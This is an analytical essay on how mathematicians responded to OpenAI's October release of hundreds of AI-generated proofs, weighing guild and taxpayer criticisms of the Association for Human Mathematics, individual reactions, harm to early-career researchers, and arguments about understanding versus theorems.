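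A stronger reply for AHM is that medicine has norms too. Before selling a new drug, a company normally has to get an ethics committee's approval for a trial, test the drug on volunteers who have given informed consent, and persuade a regulator that the drug is safe and effective. Oncologists would be furious with a company that skipped these steps, even if the drug turned out to work.

Suppose a company published hundreds of new cancer treatments in one day. It supplied complete evidence for 42% of them, warned that some of the others might have problems, and did not release the system that found the treatments. Most oncologists would want to see the treatments, and many would also be angry about how the company released them. AHM's request for scepticism about OpenAI's "publication model" resembles the second reaction.

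Still, the reply has limits. Medicine has strict rules largely because a bad drug can kill people, whereas a wrong proof on GitHub wastes some readers' time. A clinical trial may also take years and leave much uncertainty, while a computer can check a finished Lean proof quickly and leave almost none, provided the formal statement is the right one. And medicine has many rules about how to test and sell a treatment, but none requiring oncologists to ask for research before anyone else may do it. The norms of medicine therefore support AHM's complaint about how the results were released, but not the sentence that Hall mocked.

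### The guild charge

In medieval Europe, a guild was an association of craftsmen or merchants that controlled who could practise a trade in a town and how. Accusing AHM of protecting a guild means accusing its members of defending their own jobs and status while claiming to defend mathematics.

AHM's founding announcement, which the website Proofs and Prompts carried on 12 September, gives the charge some support. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) wrote that its main goal was "to protect mathematics and its practitioners from the jaws of AI companies". It asks members to commit publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated texts. A third commitment, to do without AI in core mathematical activities, is optional. A group that protects practitioners and sets working methods for its members has something in common with a guild.

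But guilds kept people out, whereas anyone may join AHM without paying a fee. Participation in its working groups is voluntary, and someone who never joins can still prove theorems, use AI to prove them, and publish the results. AHM has no power to license or fine mathematicians.

AHM's working groups might eventually acquire some influence over outsiders. Their main topics are teaching, hiring and journal policies, and the announcement says members will work on policies for journals, departments and professional organisations. A journal that refused all AI-written papers on AHM's advice would affect many people who had never signed anything. A department that favoured job candidates who avoided AI would look even more like part of a guild. But a hiring policy could simply be advice on how to judge a candidate whose papers a model might have written.

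Mathematicians who welcome AI also want to change hiring. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) the day before OpenAI's release. They argued that departments should rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. They also wanted mathematicians to use AI widely while respecting colleagues who chose not to. AHM's interest in hiring rules is therefore poor evidence that it wants to keep competitors out.

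Aaronson made the best case for something like Kirsch's charge, though he wrote about careers rather than guilds. He rejected as "totally untenable" the idea that nobody should use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems because it would spoil their fun. He argued that nobody had explained why holding back would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers, and that mathematical problems are open to anyone, even "a hated corporation". He added that a ban would be impossible to enforce once anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription had a model that could solve the problems.

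Aaronson described a caricature of AHM's position. AHM had not mentioned fun, and had asked mathematicians only to withdraw their own labour. But it had also attacked OpenAI for ignoring AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. AHM clearly would have preferred the model not to attempt these problems, so Aaronson's objections do apply to AHM.

AHM wrote that the norms of research guarantee that mathematics remains "trustworthy, ethically researched, and in the public interest", but didn't explain what the public would lose if OpenAI broke those norms. It comes closer to explaining this on its website, where it says that mathematical progress depends on human expertise, that people develop this expertise through writing and careful thinking, and that students are losing the chance to do so. If this is right, the public could eventually run short of people able to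 judge what a model has proved or to see where a theorem might be useful.

That is a real public interest, but it doesn't mean companies should leave open problems alone. A hospital would not withhold a new treatment so that trainee doctors could keep practising on the disease. In Proofs and Prompts, Juhász wrote that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not preserve unsolved problems "merely to protect a familiar way of working". He admitted that he feared for his own job, and thought that many recent statements confused such fears with the purpose of research. Students could develop their expertise by working through the October proofs, simplifying them and finding better ones, though it is less clear whether universities would pay them to do it.

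Aaronson's second point, that problems are open to everybody, is the strongest of the three. He imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, "who asked *you* to prove all these bizarre new identities?" In 1913 Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a university degree, sent Hardy pages of unsolicited formulas. Hardy recognised their quality and arranged for Ramanujan to come to Cambridge, which he would not have done if mathematicians accepted only work they had requested.

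The story is less useful as a guide to how the profession should treat OpenAI. Hardy could reply to Ramanujan's letter with questions, and the two men later worked together for years. OpenAI did supply proofs, which Ramanujan's letter mostly lacked, but the hundreds of papers mathematicians received in October came from a model they could not use. So AHM could welcome unexpected results from outsiders and still reasonably ask to put questions to the system that had produced them.

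The third point weakens both AHM's appeal and the guild charge. A guild that cannot enforce its rules cannot protect its members' trade. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote that language models could already produce a decent, sometimes excellent, mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. If that ability spreads, boycotting one company will not reserve open problems for humans. A boycott might still deny OpenAI expert advice and the approval of respected mathematicians, which seems a more realistic aim.

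None of this establishes the motives of AHM's members, which are hard to infer from a public statement. Writing in September about the medallists' declaration, Cowen did not accept the most cynical interpretation of it. He admitted that he had a similar interest, because much of his own status depended on particular ways of thinking about economics. He found it disturbing that fewer economists might carry these in their heads once an AI could supply the answers, but he still expected AI to bring enormous benefits to economics.

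Cowen relied on the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between seen and unseen effects. Mathematicians can see which problems have been solved and which careers depended on them, but not yet the mathematics that the new results will make possible. On this account, a mathematician could be sincere, and not protecting a guild, and still judge the release too harshly. This is a more plausible criticism of AHM than Kirsch's, since it doesn't require anyone to be acting in bad faith. But it holds only if the unseen benefits arrive, and an appeal to benefits that nobody can yet see would justify almost any new technology. The papers that built on the quasi-Riemann theorem in October are early evidence for Cowen's view, but they concern only one of several hundred results.

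Pachter also criticised the medallists, but on different grounds. He agreed that AI companies were not pursuing conceptual understanding, but thought the same was true of the mathematical community, which in his view had failed to look after its students and their ideas. He also found it ironic that the medallists complained of rushed announcements in a letter they said they had rushed. If he was right about students, mathematicians who object to AI on students' behalf need to show that they would treat students better. AHM has at least made teaching and hiring two of its central topics, though it was less than a month old when it issued its October statement and had little to show yet.

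Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, answered the critics by criticizing the people defending OpenAI. Her response shifted the dispute from mathematicians' motives to those of the company's supporters.

Self-interest is at least as easy to find at OpenAI, which sells access to its models and gets good advertising when one of them solves a famous problem. The Association for Human Mathematics accuses the AI industry of choosing mathematics for this purpose, regardless of the consequences for the field. If an interest in the outcome is enough to discredit AHM's argument, it discredits OpenAI's announcement as well. But not every critic of AHM defended OpenAI. Aaronson thought AHM's position untenable and also wanted mathematicians to "hold the AI companies' feet to the fire" over their behaviour in mathematics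 and the wider dangers of AI. Attacking OpenAI's supporters doesn't answer his criticism, and calling AHM a "guild" doesn't answer its complaint about how OpenAI published its results.

### Taxpayers and the ownership of mathematics

Pinsker's headline put two things side by side: mathematicians were opposing AI, and taxpayers were paying for mathematicians. To get from there to a criticism of AHM takes a few more steps. One way of setting them out is:

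1. Taxpayers pay for much of the work that mathematicians do.
2. Whoever pays for research owns what comes of it.
3. Therefore mathematicians do not own mathematics.
4. Only the owners of mathematics are entitled to object to what OpenAI has done with it.
5. Therefore AHM's members are not entitled to object.

The first premise is broadly true, although the sum is smaller than the headline might suggest. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of pure mathematics in the United States. In the early 2020s its mathematics division had a budget of roughly $250 million a year. Americans file about 160 million individual income tax returns annually, so the division cost a little over $1.50 per return:

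$250 million ÷ 160 million ≈ $1.56.

Taxpayers clearly support mathematicians, but the NSF's share of that support averages less than the price of a cup of coffee per taxpayer. Some people pay far more tax than others, and the figure leaves out other federal agencies and the state money that goes to public universities, which pay most of their professors' salaries. It also covers only one country, while the mathematics behind the October results came from many.

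The amount the public paid doesn't determine what it bought, and the argument starts to fail at its second premise. Copyright protects the wording of a paper, but nobody can own the theorem in it, including the mathematician who proved it and the government that paid the mathematician. Once somebody publishes a theorem, everyone may use it. Public funding gives taxpayers a good claim to read the papers they have paid for, but no ownership of the mathematics in them.

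This makes the third step correct for a reason unrelated to tax, so mathematicians would not own mathematics even if they had paid for all of it themselves.

AHM did not say that mathematicians own mathematics. Its statement used the phrase "our subject", but a doctor who says "our profession" isn't claiming to own medicine. AHM appealed to the norms of research and the public interest, and did not demand payment. The closest it came to a claim of ownership was its remark that mathematicians have "a particular vision of progress", which implies that they have special authority to decide what counts as an advance.

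Some mathematicians do use the word "ownership" for that kind of authority. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist and mathematician at Princeton, used it two months later in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), a guest post on Aaronson's blog. He objected that the usual question of what will happen to mathematics turned researchers into spectators. Aaronson introduced the post as being about mathematicians imposing their will on which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. A person can own mathematics in this sense without stopping anyone else from working on it.

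Etingof and Gerovitch, by contrast, used "ownership culture" to mean the profession's preoccupation with who proved what first and how many papers each person has published, a habit they wanted mathematicians to give up. AHM's October statement did not claim priority for anyone. Several of the quarrels of August and September had been about priority, so the guild critics might have found better evidence in those.

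The fourth premise is false. People often criticise things they don't own, and Pinsker owned neither mathematics nor AHM. To work, the tax argument has to rest on the duties that come with public money rather than on ownership. The argument would then be that the public pays mathematicians to advance knowledge, so they have no business obstructing a company that is advancing it faster.

Whether this is right depends on what the public is paying for. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote in Boston Review that nine out of ten NSF grant proposals from his department in one year had the word "understand" in the abstract, often in the first sentence. This is a small sample from one department, and applicants choose their words to please the funder, but it suggests that neither applicants nor funders see the grants as paying for a list of true statements. If taxpayers are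 paying for understanding, AHM was asking for the same thing.

Members of the public had disagreed about how much correct answers matter in mathematics before AHM existed. In June pseudolus (2026) posted a news report, *Mathematicians issue warning as AI rapidly gains ground*, on the technology forum Hacker News. The report covered a declaration arguing that mathematics was more than a machine for producing correct answers. One commenter replied that correct answers were definitely the most important part, and added: "I love science funding. But not because it's a jobs program for nerds." Another answered that advancing human understanding was the most important part, and that knowing why an answer is correct matters more than the answer by itself.

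AHM would have trouble dismissing the first commenter's complaint. Leech and colleagues had very roughly estimated the computing cost of an October result at $100 to $1,000. At $1,000 each, $250 million would pay for 250,000 results a year. The comparison is unfair to mathematicians because it ignores the cost of developing the model, assumes that suitable problems will never run out, and counts a result as equally valuable whether or not anyone reads it. Nobody could read 250,000 papers of this kind. Even so, a taxpayer might reasonably ask why the government should pay people to look for proofs that a machine can find much more cheaply. Mathematicians who answer "for the understanding" will have to show that they are producing it. Juhász pointed out that mathematicians had often struggled to justify their work to funding agencies, because so much of it was first pursued for its beauty and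 became useful only later.

Public money also gives the public some say over how mathematicians work. Governments decide how much to spend on mathematics, and agencies choose which proposals to support and attach conditions to the grants. The government could fund more research that uses AI, and mathematicians who wanted the money would have to adapt. But there are good reasons to leave most decisions about methods to people who know the subject. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, written by mathematicians, describes their freedom to shape the direction and methods of research as "a key source of strength". Mathematicians could be expected to say this, and it doesn't entitle them to public money on any terms they like, but it does explain why a funder interested in results might prefer not to dictate methods.

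Neither kind of claim would apply to AHM's boycott. AHM urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and a research grant does not oblige anyone to work for a private company. A professor who turns down a consulting job costs the taxpayer nothing. If publicly paid mathematicians spent months checking OpenAI's manuscripts for free, the public would in effect be subsidising the company. There might be good reasons to check them anyway, since everyone can use the theorems for free, but it is hard to see why refusing would be an abuse of public funds.

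The argument also counts against OpenAI, whose models learned mathematics from a literature that public money had helped to pay for. If payment gives taxpayers a claim to the results of publicly funded research, they have at least some claim on a model that depended on it. The mathematician Marco Gualtieri of the University of Toronto had made a related complaint in August, in *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026), a letter for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He described the leading American AI laboratories as "predatory" towards the institutions that had made language models possible. He thought the laboratories seemed to want to privatise all scientific inquiry and sell it back by subscription.

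Gualtieri objected to who controlled the technology, not to the technology itself. He thought it could start an era of expansion, in which mathematicians questioned the entire literature as if in conversation and escaped the narrow specialisation of the past century. Harris traced the AI industry's reliance on mathematics further back, to nineteenth-century work on infinite sums, which led through Georg Cantor's theory of sets to the theory of computation and then to AI. Mathematicians had done much of this work to understand something, with no product in mind.

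OpenAI could reasonably answer that governments fund basic research partly so that companies can use it, and that a firm that designs a bridge with publicly funded mathematics doesn't owe the public the bridge. OpenAI had also put all 722 papers online, free to read. But the bridge argument conflicts with the second premise, because it implies that paying for research doesn't make someone the owner of everything that follows from it. A critic who uses that premise against AHM has to explain why it applies to a professor's opinions and not to a company's model.

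In an essay written before the release, Harris said that cuts to graduate programmes had left the United States with 200 fewer mathematics PhDs in a single year. He calculated that the combined market value of the ventures pursuing AI mathematics could fund 200 PhDs a year for 500 years, or 100,000 in all.

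## Indignation, worry and fascination among mathematicians in October

While outsiders mocked the AHM statement, mathematicians were still trying to work out what OpenAI had released. On 8 October the Spanish technology site Xataka published *Una parte de la comunidad matemática está en pie de guerra* (López, 2026), a report whose headline described part of the mathematical community as on a war footing against the company. López opened more gently, writing that some mathematicians were indignant, others were worried and many were fascinated, all with good reason.

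She named nobody in those opening sentences and gave no figures. Her evidence for the indignation was the AHM statement, which she quoted at length under a heading about the most critical mathematicians being horrified. The quotation shows that AHM was indignant but not how many other people were. She supported the claim of fascination by pointing to the results, including Navier–Stokes and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and wrote that an AI could now take on problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Readers might find that fascinating or worrying, but it isn't testimony from people who felt either way.

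López used "many" only for the fascinated mathematicians, so a reader who saw just the headline would have got the proportions wrong. Her groups can also overlap, since a number theorist can be delighted by a theorem and furious about how OpenAI published it.

The mood had been calmer a few days earlier. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog the day before the release, described a meeting of science and technology start-ups where people asked Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, how mathematicians were taking the news about AI. He surprised them by saying he found the tone on Tao's blog and on Proofs and Prompts "generally positive and encouraging". He also thought basic parts of mathematicians' working lives were bound to change. By 8 October, Tao's blog had carried the AHM statement, and more and more people were describing their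 shock on Proofs and Prompts.

### The Proofs and Prompts collection

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) is the closest thing to direct evidence of what mathematicians felt. The blog's hosts posted it on 8 October, added to it the next day and invited readers to email short reactions for another week. They wanted to record the community's "gut feeling today".

Contributors to the collection chose to take part, so it is not a survey, and people who follow a blog about mathematics and AI probably have stronger views on the subject than most mathematicians. The hosts did not explain in their introduction how they had found the first contributors. Everyone signed by name only, without an affiliation or career stage, to make clear that "we are all in this together". This gives a doctoral student's reaction the same standing as a professor's, but it also means that readers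 can't tell whether students felt differently from professors.

The first six reactions on the page mainly express astonishment at the results (Tim Santens, Roman Sauer and Xiaolei Wu), sadness or anxiety about the profession (Nicholas Williams and Henry Bradford), and anger with OpenAI (Henry Wilton). The page has more than a hundred reactions, so these six are too few to estimate how common each feeling was.

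Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and wrote that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". He added that much could be said about how the AI laboratories behave, but did not elaborate. He expected mathematics as a research discipline to change massively now that the models exist.

Sauer had a more personal reason to be astonished, because he found his own favourite technique in the release. It replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up as the Earth does to someone standing on it, with a layered object from ergodic theory. That field studies how systems behave on average over long periods. The technique had surprised him a few times by working where he had no reason to expect it. He had most recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on a kind of large-scale curvature, and Hannah Alpert had then extended their work. The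 technique and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems that Sauer said could not be farther apart. He described the solutions as "deeply creative".

In August, Steven Miller had also recognised his own argument in an OpenAI paper and had accused the company of effectively plagiarising it. Sauer made no such complaint. He wrote that the two papers "appear" in the solutions, which suggests that this time the manuscripts cited them. He concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever they currently regard as the human part of the subject, because their role would keep shrinking. He wanted them to "radically expand our view of what a mathematician is and does", though he didn't say what the larger role would include.

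Wu was at home in China on the last day of a week-long national holiday, and woke up to many messages with the same PDF attached. Wu found "almost all the major open problems in my field" in the group theory section. One was about Thompson's group F, a group of ways to stretch and squeeze a line segment. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether it is amenable, which roughly means that there is a fair way to take averages over the whole group. According to OpenAI's paper, it is not. Wu had tried the problem many times with ChatGPT, and guessed that solving it would have taken a newer model or more computing power.

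Wu had expected this day to come about a year later. Over the following hours, some mathematicians claimed online that the problems OpenAI had solved in their fields weren't so important. Wu commented, "I guess I had already passed that stage." The early reactions in general may not reflect settled views, since people were still changing their minds as they wrote.

Williams accepted that mathematicians had learnt many new facts from the release, and said the end goal must always be human understanding. He pointed out that mathematicians also decide what the good conjectures should be. But he thought an era was ending in which the ability to solve problems distinguished mathematicians from other people, and found this sad for those who like solving them.

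Bradford felt disoriented and worried most about the next generation. It takes years of effort to become good enough at mathematics to contribute to it, and he feared that bright young people would no longer have enough incentive to try. He still hoped that AI tools would enrich people's understanding of mathematics. For that to happen, he wrote, mathematicians would have to agree on a realistic path for a young scholar to become established.

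Wilton listed three results he cared about a lot, including a solution of the Boone–Higman conjecture in group theory, and said there were at least ten more. He expected checking and digesting them to take months. He called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for", and thought OpenAI would happily destroy the community's structures for financial gain.

He argued that open problems are a resource that mathematicians build up over decades or even centuries, and use to set long-term goals and measure progress. He explained better than AHM did what mathematicians might lose when a company solves hundreds of problems at once. A solved problem can still lead to new ones, but mathematicians can no longer use it to test how far their methods have come.

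Wilton's more specific complaints vary in strength. He objected that the papers named no authors, which implied to him that mathematics was no longer a human activity. He thought it unjust that OpenAI's valuable models had learned to reason from work mathematicians had shared for free. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't submitted the papers to journals. But submitting 722 papers at once would have overwhelmed the volunteer reviewers, and AGMAI had recommended journals only for papers that some mathematician fully understands. Wilton's claim that OpenAI had withheld its failure rates was partly wrong. The company had said that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, but Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not list every one.

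### Admiring the theorems and disliking the papers

Aaronson titled his 7 October blog post "The Mathocalypse", which sounds despairing, but he called that Tuesday one of the biggest days in mathematical history and described some of the results as treasures from Aladdin's cave. One result answered a question about quantum computing that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers had expected.

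Aaronson's wife, the theoretical computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had more to lose than he did. She had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. After the release, their nine-year-old son told her that she had got "cooked" by a robot. Aaronson thought she was probably feeling every emotion at once. She could at least feel vindicated, since she had always believed the conjecture was true when many colleagues did not.

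The proof came with a Lean certificate, so the main difficulty was understanding it. Moshkovitz texted her husband that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics. It cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, and she thought it was impossible to read without an AI's help. She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, to state the guarantees behind one component of the proof, and it had to combine claims from all over the paper. The proof depends on a new code (a way of storing information with built-in redundancy) that she called "some alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code existed.

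Moshkovitz's messages contain nearly every complaint that mathematicians made about the manuscripts, but they are also full of curiosity. She imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out, and she thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens".

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, was more critical. In an article for The Conversation, she asked whether this was the "mathocalypse". The Australian Computer Society republished the article in Information Age as *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A senior colleague had told her that the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The remark spread further when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted it on a social network for mathematicians. Lee called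 some of the results groundbreaking, but argued that a release even experts couldn't read was a strange way to help mathematics progress.

The rest of Lee's case is less convincing. She asked ChatGPT about the results, and it called at least one of the prominent ones "a serious hallucination". She was using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and weaker model than the one that had produced the proofs, and its opinion is little evidence of whether any of them are correct. She also wrote that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had alleged that OpenAI accessed their data. Buckmaster had said he did not know whether it had, and that he was not accusing anyone.

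Lee suggested that OpenAI might want to change the subject after the Navier–Stokes dispute, or to seem close to building artificial general intelligence, AI that could surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. She noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly hoped for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. These motives are plausible and would give mathematicians a reason to be wary of OpenAI's publicity, but they don't affect the quality of the theorems.

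The Verge, an American technology site, interviewed the largest group of mathematicians. 机器之心's *OpenAI搅乱数学界* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of The Verge's report, says the site spoke to more than 30. Several needed almost an hour just to get through the list of contents and abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages. Most agreed that it could take years to understand everything in the release.

Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, skimmed the paper on the problem he knew best and could make almost no sense of it. He said he would have spent no more time on it if a person had written it, and pointed out that there were 721 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London searched his own field, algebraic number theory, and found about six results that stood out, almost none of which seemed to have a Lean proof. He could read papers that might be wrong, let other people read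 them first, or wait for someone to formalize them.

Nalini Joshi of the University of Sydney was concerned that some of the papers had very short reference lists, given OpenAI's record on giving credit. Yet several mathematicians told The Verge that their first impressions were much better than they had feared, though they admitted that OpenAI's earlier papers had set a low bar. Some had privately been calling the coming release the "slopocalypse", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output.

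Mathematicians also admired some of the work. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, thought dozens of the results might be good enough to make their author a serious contender for a Fields Medal. Leech and colleagues were more cautious and counted at least three. The difference is partly a matter of taste, and nobody had been able to read enough of the papers to settle it. Lichtman also pointed out that the results come from ingenious uses of existing techniques. Signal Desk, a news site that also summarized The Verge's report, called this encouraging. If existing techniques can still produce results like these, both people and models may be able to prove many more theorems with them.

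Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a number theorist at the University of Connecticut, doesn't clearly belong to any one group. He told The Verge that even skimming the abstracts was overwhelming. Leech and colleagues linked to his contribution to the Proofs and Prompts collection when they suggested that 6 October might be the biggest day in the history of mathematics.

People like Lozano-Robledo and Moshkovitz got little space in coverage of whether mathematics was finished or at war. On 9 October, Barker (2026) asked in *Mathspocalypse now*, a round-up for The Week, whether AI had made mathematics pointless. Barker quoted Aaronson comparing mathematicians to a hunter-gatherer who has spent a lifetime learning to survive in a rainforest, and then sees a giant resort hotel go up next door. In this comparison the hunter-gatherer's skills lose their value, but the hotel offers comforts such as heated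 pools. Barker also quoted Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, calling the situation "heartbreaking" for the community. Her remark links to a Quanta item of 5 October, so she was not reacting to the release.

### Early-career researchers

Mathematicians who spoke to The Verge mostly described other people's losses. Colva Roney-Dougal, a professor at the University of St Andrews, knew colleagues who had prepared grant applications and then lost the main goals of the proposed research. Scott Armstrong, another mathematician, knew of a team for whom the release covered almost all of their research plan. Buckmaster had heard of at least three people whose whole programmes the release had devastated, and said that it had destroyed the paths some early-career mathematicians had been following.

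Buckmaster was already in a dispute with OpenAI, so he may have been more willing than others to believe the worst of it, but Roney-Dougal and Armstrong told similar stories. Their accounts show that the release ended some research projects. The accounts can't be used to work out how many, because none of the three named the people affected and some of their examples may be the same.

机器之心 lists probability, combinatorics and theoretical computer science among the fields hit hardest, and says that parts of group theory were in effect bulldozed. Some mathematicians joked that they were lucky to work on something unfashionable, but the joke became less funny when people searched the papers and found their own work cited.

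Losing a problem to OpenAI harms a young mathematician more than an established one. A professor with a permanent post may be heartbroken, but still has a salary while looking for a new subject. A doctoral student needs original results for a thesis, and usually has only a few years of funding in which to find them. A postdoctoral researcher on a short contract needs papers for the next job application. If OpenAI publishes the theorem either of them was trying to prove, several years of work may seem to be only a slower way of reaching a known result.

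Mathematicians have always run the risk that a rival will solve their problem first. A rival usually solves only one problem, so the student who loses it can switch to a neighbouring one. In October OpenAI published results on many neighbouring problems at once, and its model might solve the next one too, which makes the usual advice to switch problems much less useful.

OpenAI could not have avoided all of this harm by waiting. Once the model had a proof, a student working on the same problem was trying to prove something already proved, whether or not the student knew it. Keeping the proof secret for a year would have wasted another year of some people's work, which is a good argument for AGMAI's advice to publish quickly. OpenAI could have helped by warning the researchers most affected, or by publishing a list of the problems the model had failed to solve. A student could then at least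 have chosen a problem from that list, though a better model might solve it before the thesis was finished.

The loss may also not be total. A student whose approach differs from the model's still has something new, and so does one who can turn an unreadable proof into an argument that people can follow. Examiners, hiring committees and funders will decide whether this is enough for a doctorate or a job. Signal Desk suggested that universities and funders might have to pay for and reward explaining and checking AI results as real research. Until they do, a young mathematician who spends a year making sense of an OpenAI paper is taking a considerable career risk.

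### How far AHM spoke for mathematicians

AHM made its strongest claims on behalf of mathematicians in general, about what they had asked for and what they count as progress. Aaronson objected that the association's members spoke for themselves, not for the whole community. He is right that AHM lacked the authority to speak for everyone, since no vote or survey had given it a mandate. It is less clear how many mathematicians agreed with it.

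A good number of mathematicians agreed with AHM about the manner of the release. Wilton's description of a tsunami is close to what AHM called a demonstration of power, and Hassett, Buzzard and Lee all had trouble with the papers. Williams shared the association's view that understanding is the goal. Even Aaronson, who had little patience with AHM, was glad that mathematicians were pressing AI companies to behave better.

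Far fewer mathematicians seem to have shared AHM's view that the release did not advance the subject. Williams thought that mathematicians had learnt a lot of new facts, Sauer admired the creativity of two solutions that had used his own technique, and Lichtman saw dozens of results that might be Fields Medal work. Sauer understood enough of those two solutions in a single night to recognise what was original in them, which counts against the possible defence of AHM that new facts aren't progress until people understand them.

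Support for the boycott is the hardest to judge. Santens, Sauer, Wu, Williams and Bradford did not suggest that anyone stop working with OpenAI. This would be stronger evidence against AHM if they had been responding to its statement, but Sauer was writing about the night of the release and Wu about 7 October, the day AHM published, so those two may not have seen it. The fact that none of the five suggested a boycott shows only that it was not their first thought.

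The Fields medallists' declaration is better evidence of what many mathematicians would sign. Nearly 8,000 people endorsed it before the October release, and some of them may have become angrier since. But the declaration didn't mention a boycott, so AHM can't count them as supporters of one.

Tao's case shows that a signature is a poor guide to someone's attitude to AI. In June, Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) presented him as a leading AI enthusiast. In September, he wrote that he was proud to be among the first to sign the medallists' declaration, which opens by acknowledging that AI models can now solve major problems in many fields. In October, he gave AHM space on his blog. The following month he spoke to a packed hall at Harvard, and FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that he expected the future of the subject to be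 "quite bright".

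## The argument over what mathematics is for

The mathematicians who disliked the October release disagreed with its admirers about whether a correct proof advances mathematics when hardly anyone understands it. Few of them said that the theorems were false. In its statement, AHM assumed without argument that such a proof does not advance mathematics. Both sides have good arguments, the oldest from 1993, but the people who made them did not address AHM by name.

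### Understanding as the product

William Thurston, an American geometer and Fields medallist, made the best case for AHM's view decades before AHM existed. Mathematicians at the time were arguing heatedly about whether traditional proofs were becoming obsolete, according to Scientific American's *How William Thurston (RIP) Helped Bring About "The Death of Proof"*. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993), Thurston argued that mathematicians should not measure their progress in theorems. He preferred to ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics", and he judged their work by whether it helps people think about the subject more clearly.

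One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. He also described beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. In October, the physicist Rikab Gambhir made a similar point as a joke in *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), which called the release every mathematician's childhood dream, a list of 700 "highly obscure barely-readable facts" that nobody can understand.

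Thurston explained what he meant by understanding with the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes. People can think of it as the slope of a tangent line, as a speed, or as a rule for manipulating symbols. The rule turns x² into 2x, so at x = 3 the answer is 6. A student can apply the rule correctly without knowing why it works. It helps to picture a 3-by-3 square whose sides grow by a tiny length h. The area grows by two strips of area 3h each and a negligible corner:

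(3 + h)² − 3² = 6h + h².

The rule and the picture both give 6, but the picture also suggests what will happen with a cube. Thurston warned that such differences start to disappear when people translate their ideas into formal definitions. A Lean file consists almost entirely of formal definitions and steps.

Thurston accepted that a result can be useful before people understand it, because they sometimes need a theorem only to quote it and rely on it. He also welcomed efforts to formalize mathematics by computer, which he expected to simplify and clarify the subject. His essay therefore supports AHM's view of the goal of mathematics, but not its rejection of the whole October release.

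### Credit for theorems

As a young man, Thurston got far ahead of everyone else in the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved major theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay away because they thought he was "cleaning it out". Thurston believed that many approachable questions remained. He blamed the departures partly on his own papers, which were hard to learn from, and partly on the profession's habit of giving credit for theorems. Newcomers needed that credit, and he was likely to prove the theorems first.

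Thurston worked differently on his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, concentrated on explaining how he thought, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. Others found their own proofs, and the field thrived. This is one man's account of two fields, and the second may have thrived because it was richer. It is still a useful precedent for October, when OpenAI published answers in dozens of fields at once, in papers often harder to learn from than Thurston's.

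In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia and founded a machine-learning start-up, once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He never wrote up the proof, and he thinks claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to do so. He is also proud of two definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. They made one of the paper's theorems easy to prove, but his reputation comes from using one of them to solve a well-known conjecture. In his account, mathematicians get credit for theorems, although the hard and valuable work is finding the right concepts.

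skybrian, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, a page of extracts from the essay, reproduces Bessis's explanation of why this system lasted. People could rarely solve a big conjecture without inventing new concepts, so a solution was good evidence that its author had invented some. AI models can now supply the solution without that evidence meaning much. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, which the profession had mistaken for the product long before anyone trained a model.

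Bessis illustrates the danger with Math Inc, a company that used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing. Volunteers who build Mathlib, Lean's main library, had spent years on the same project. They write general definitions that others can reuse, whereas the company produced about 200,000 lines of code that nobody could easily build on. The company also took the credit for being first, which left little reward for anyone who tidies up the code. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers, Mathlib and a store of correct but unintelligible proofs that he calls "Mathslop".

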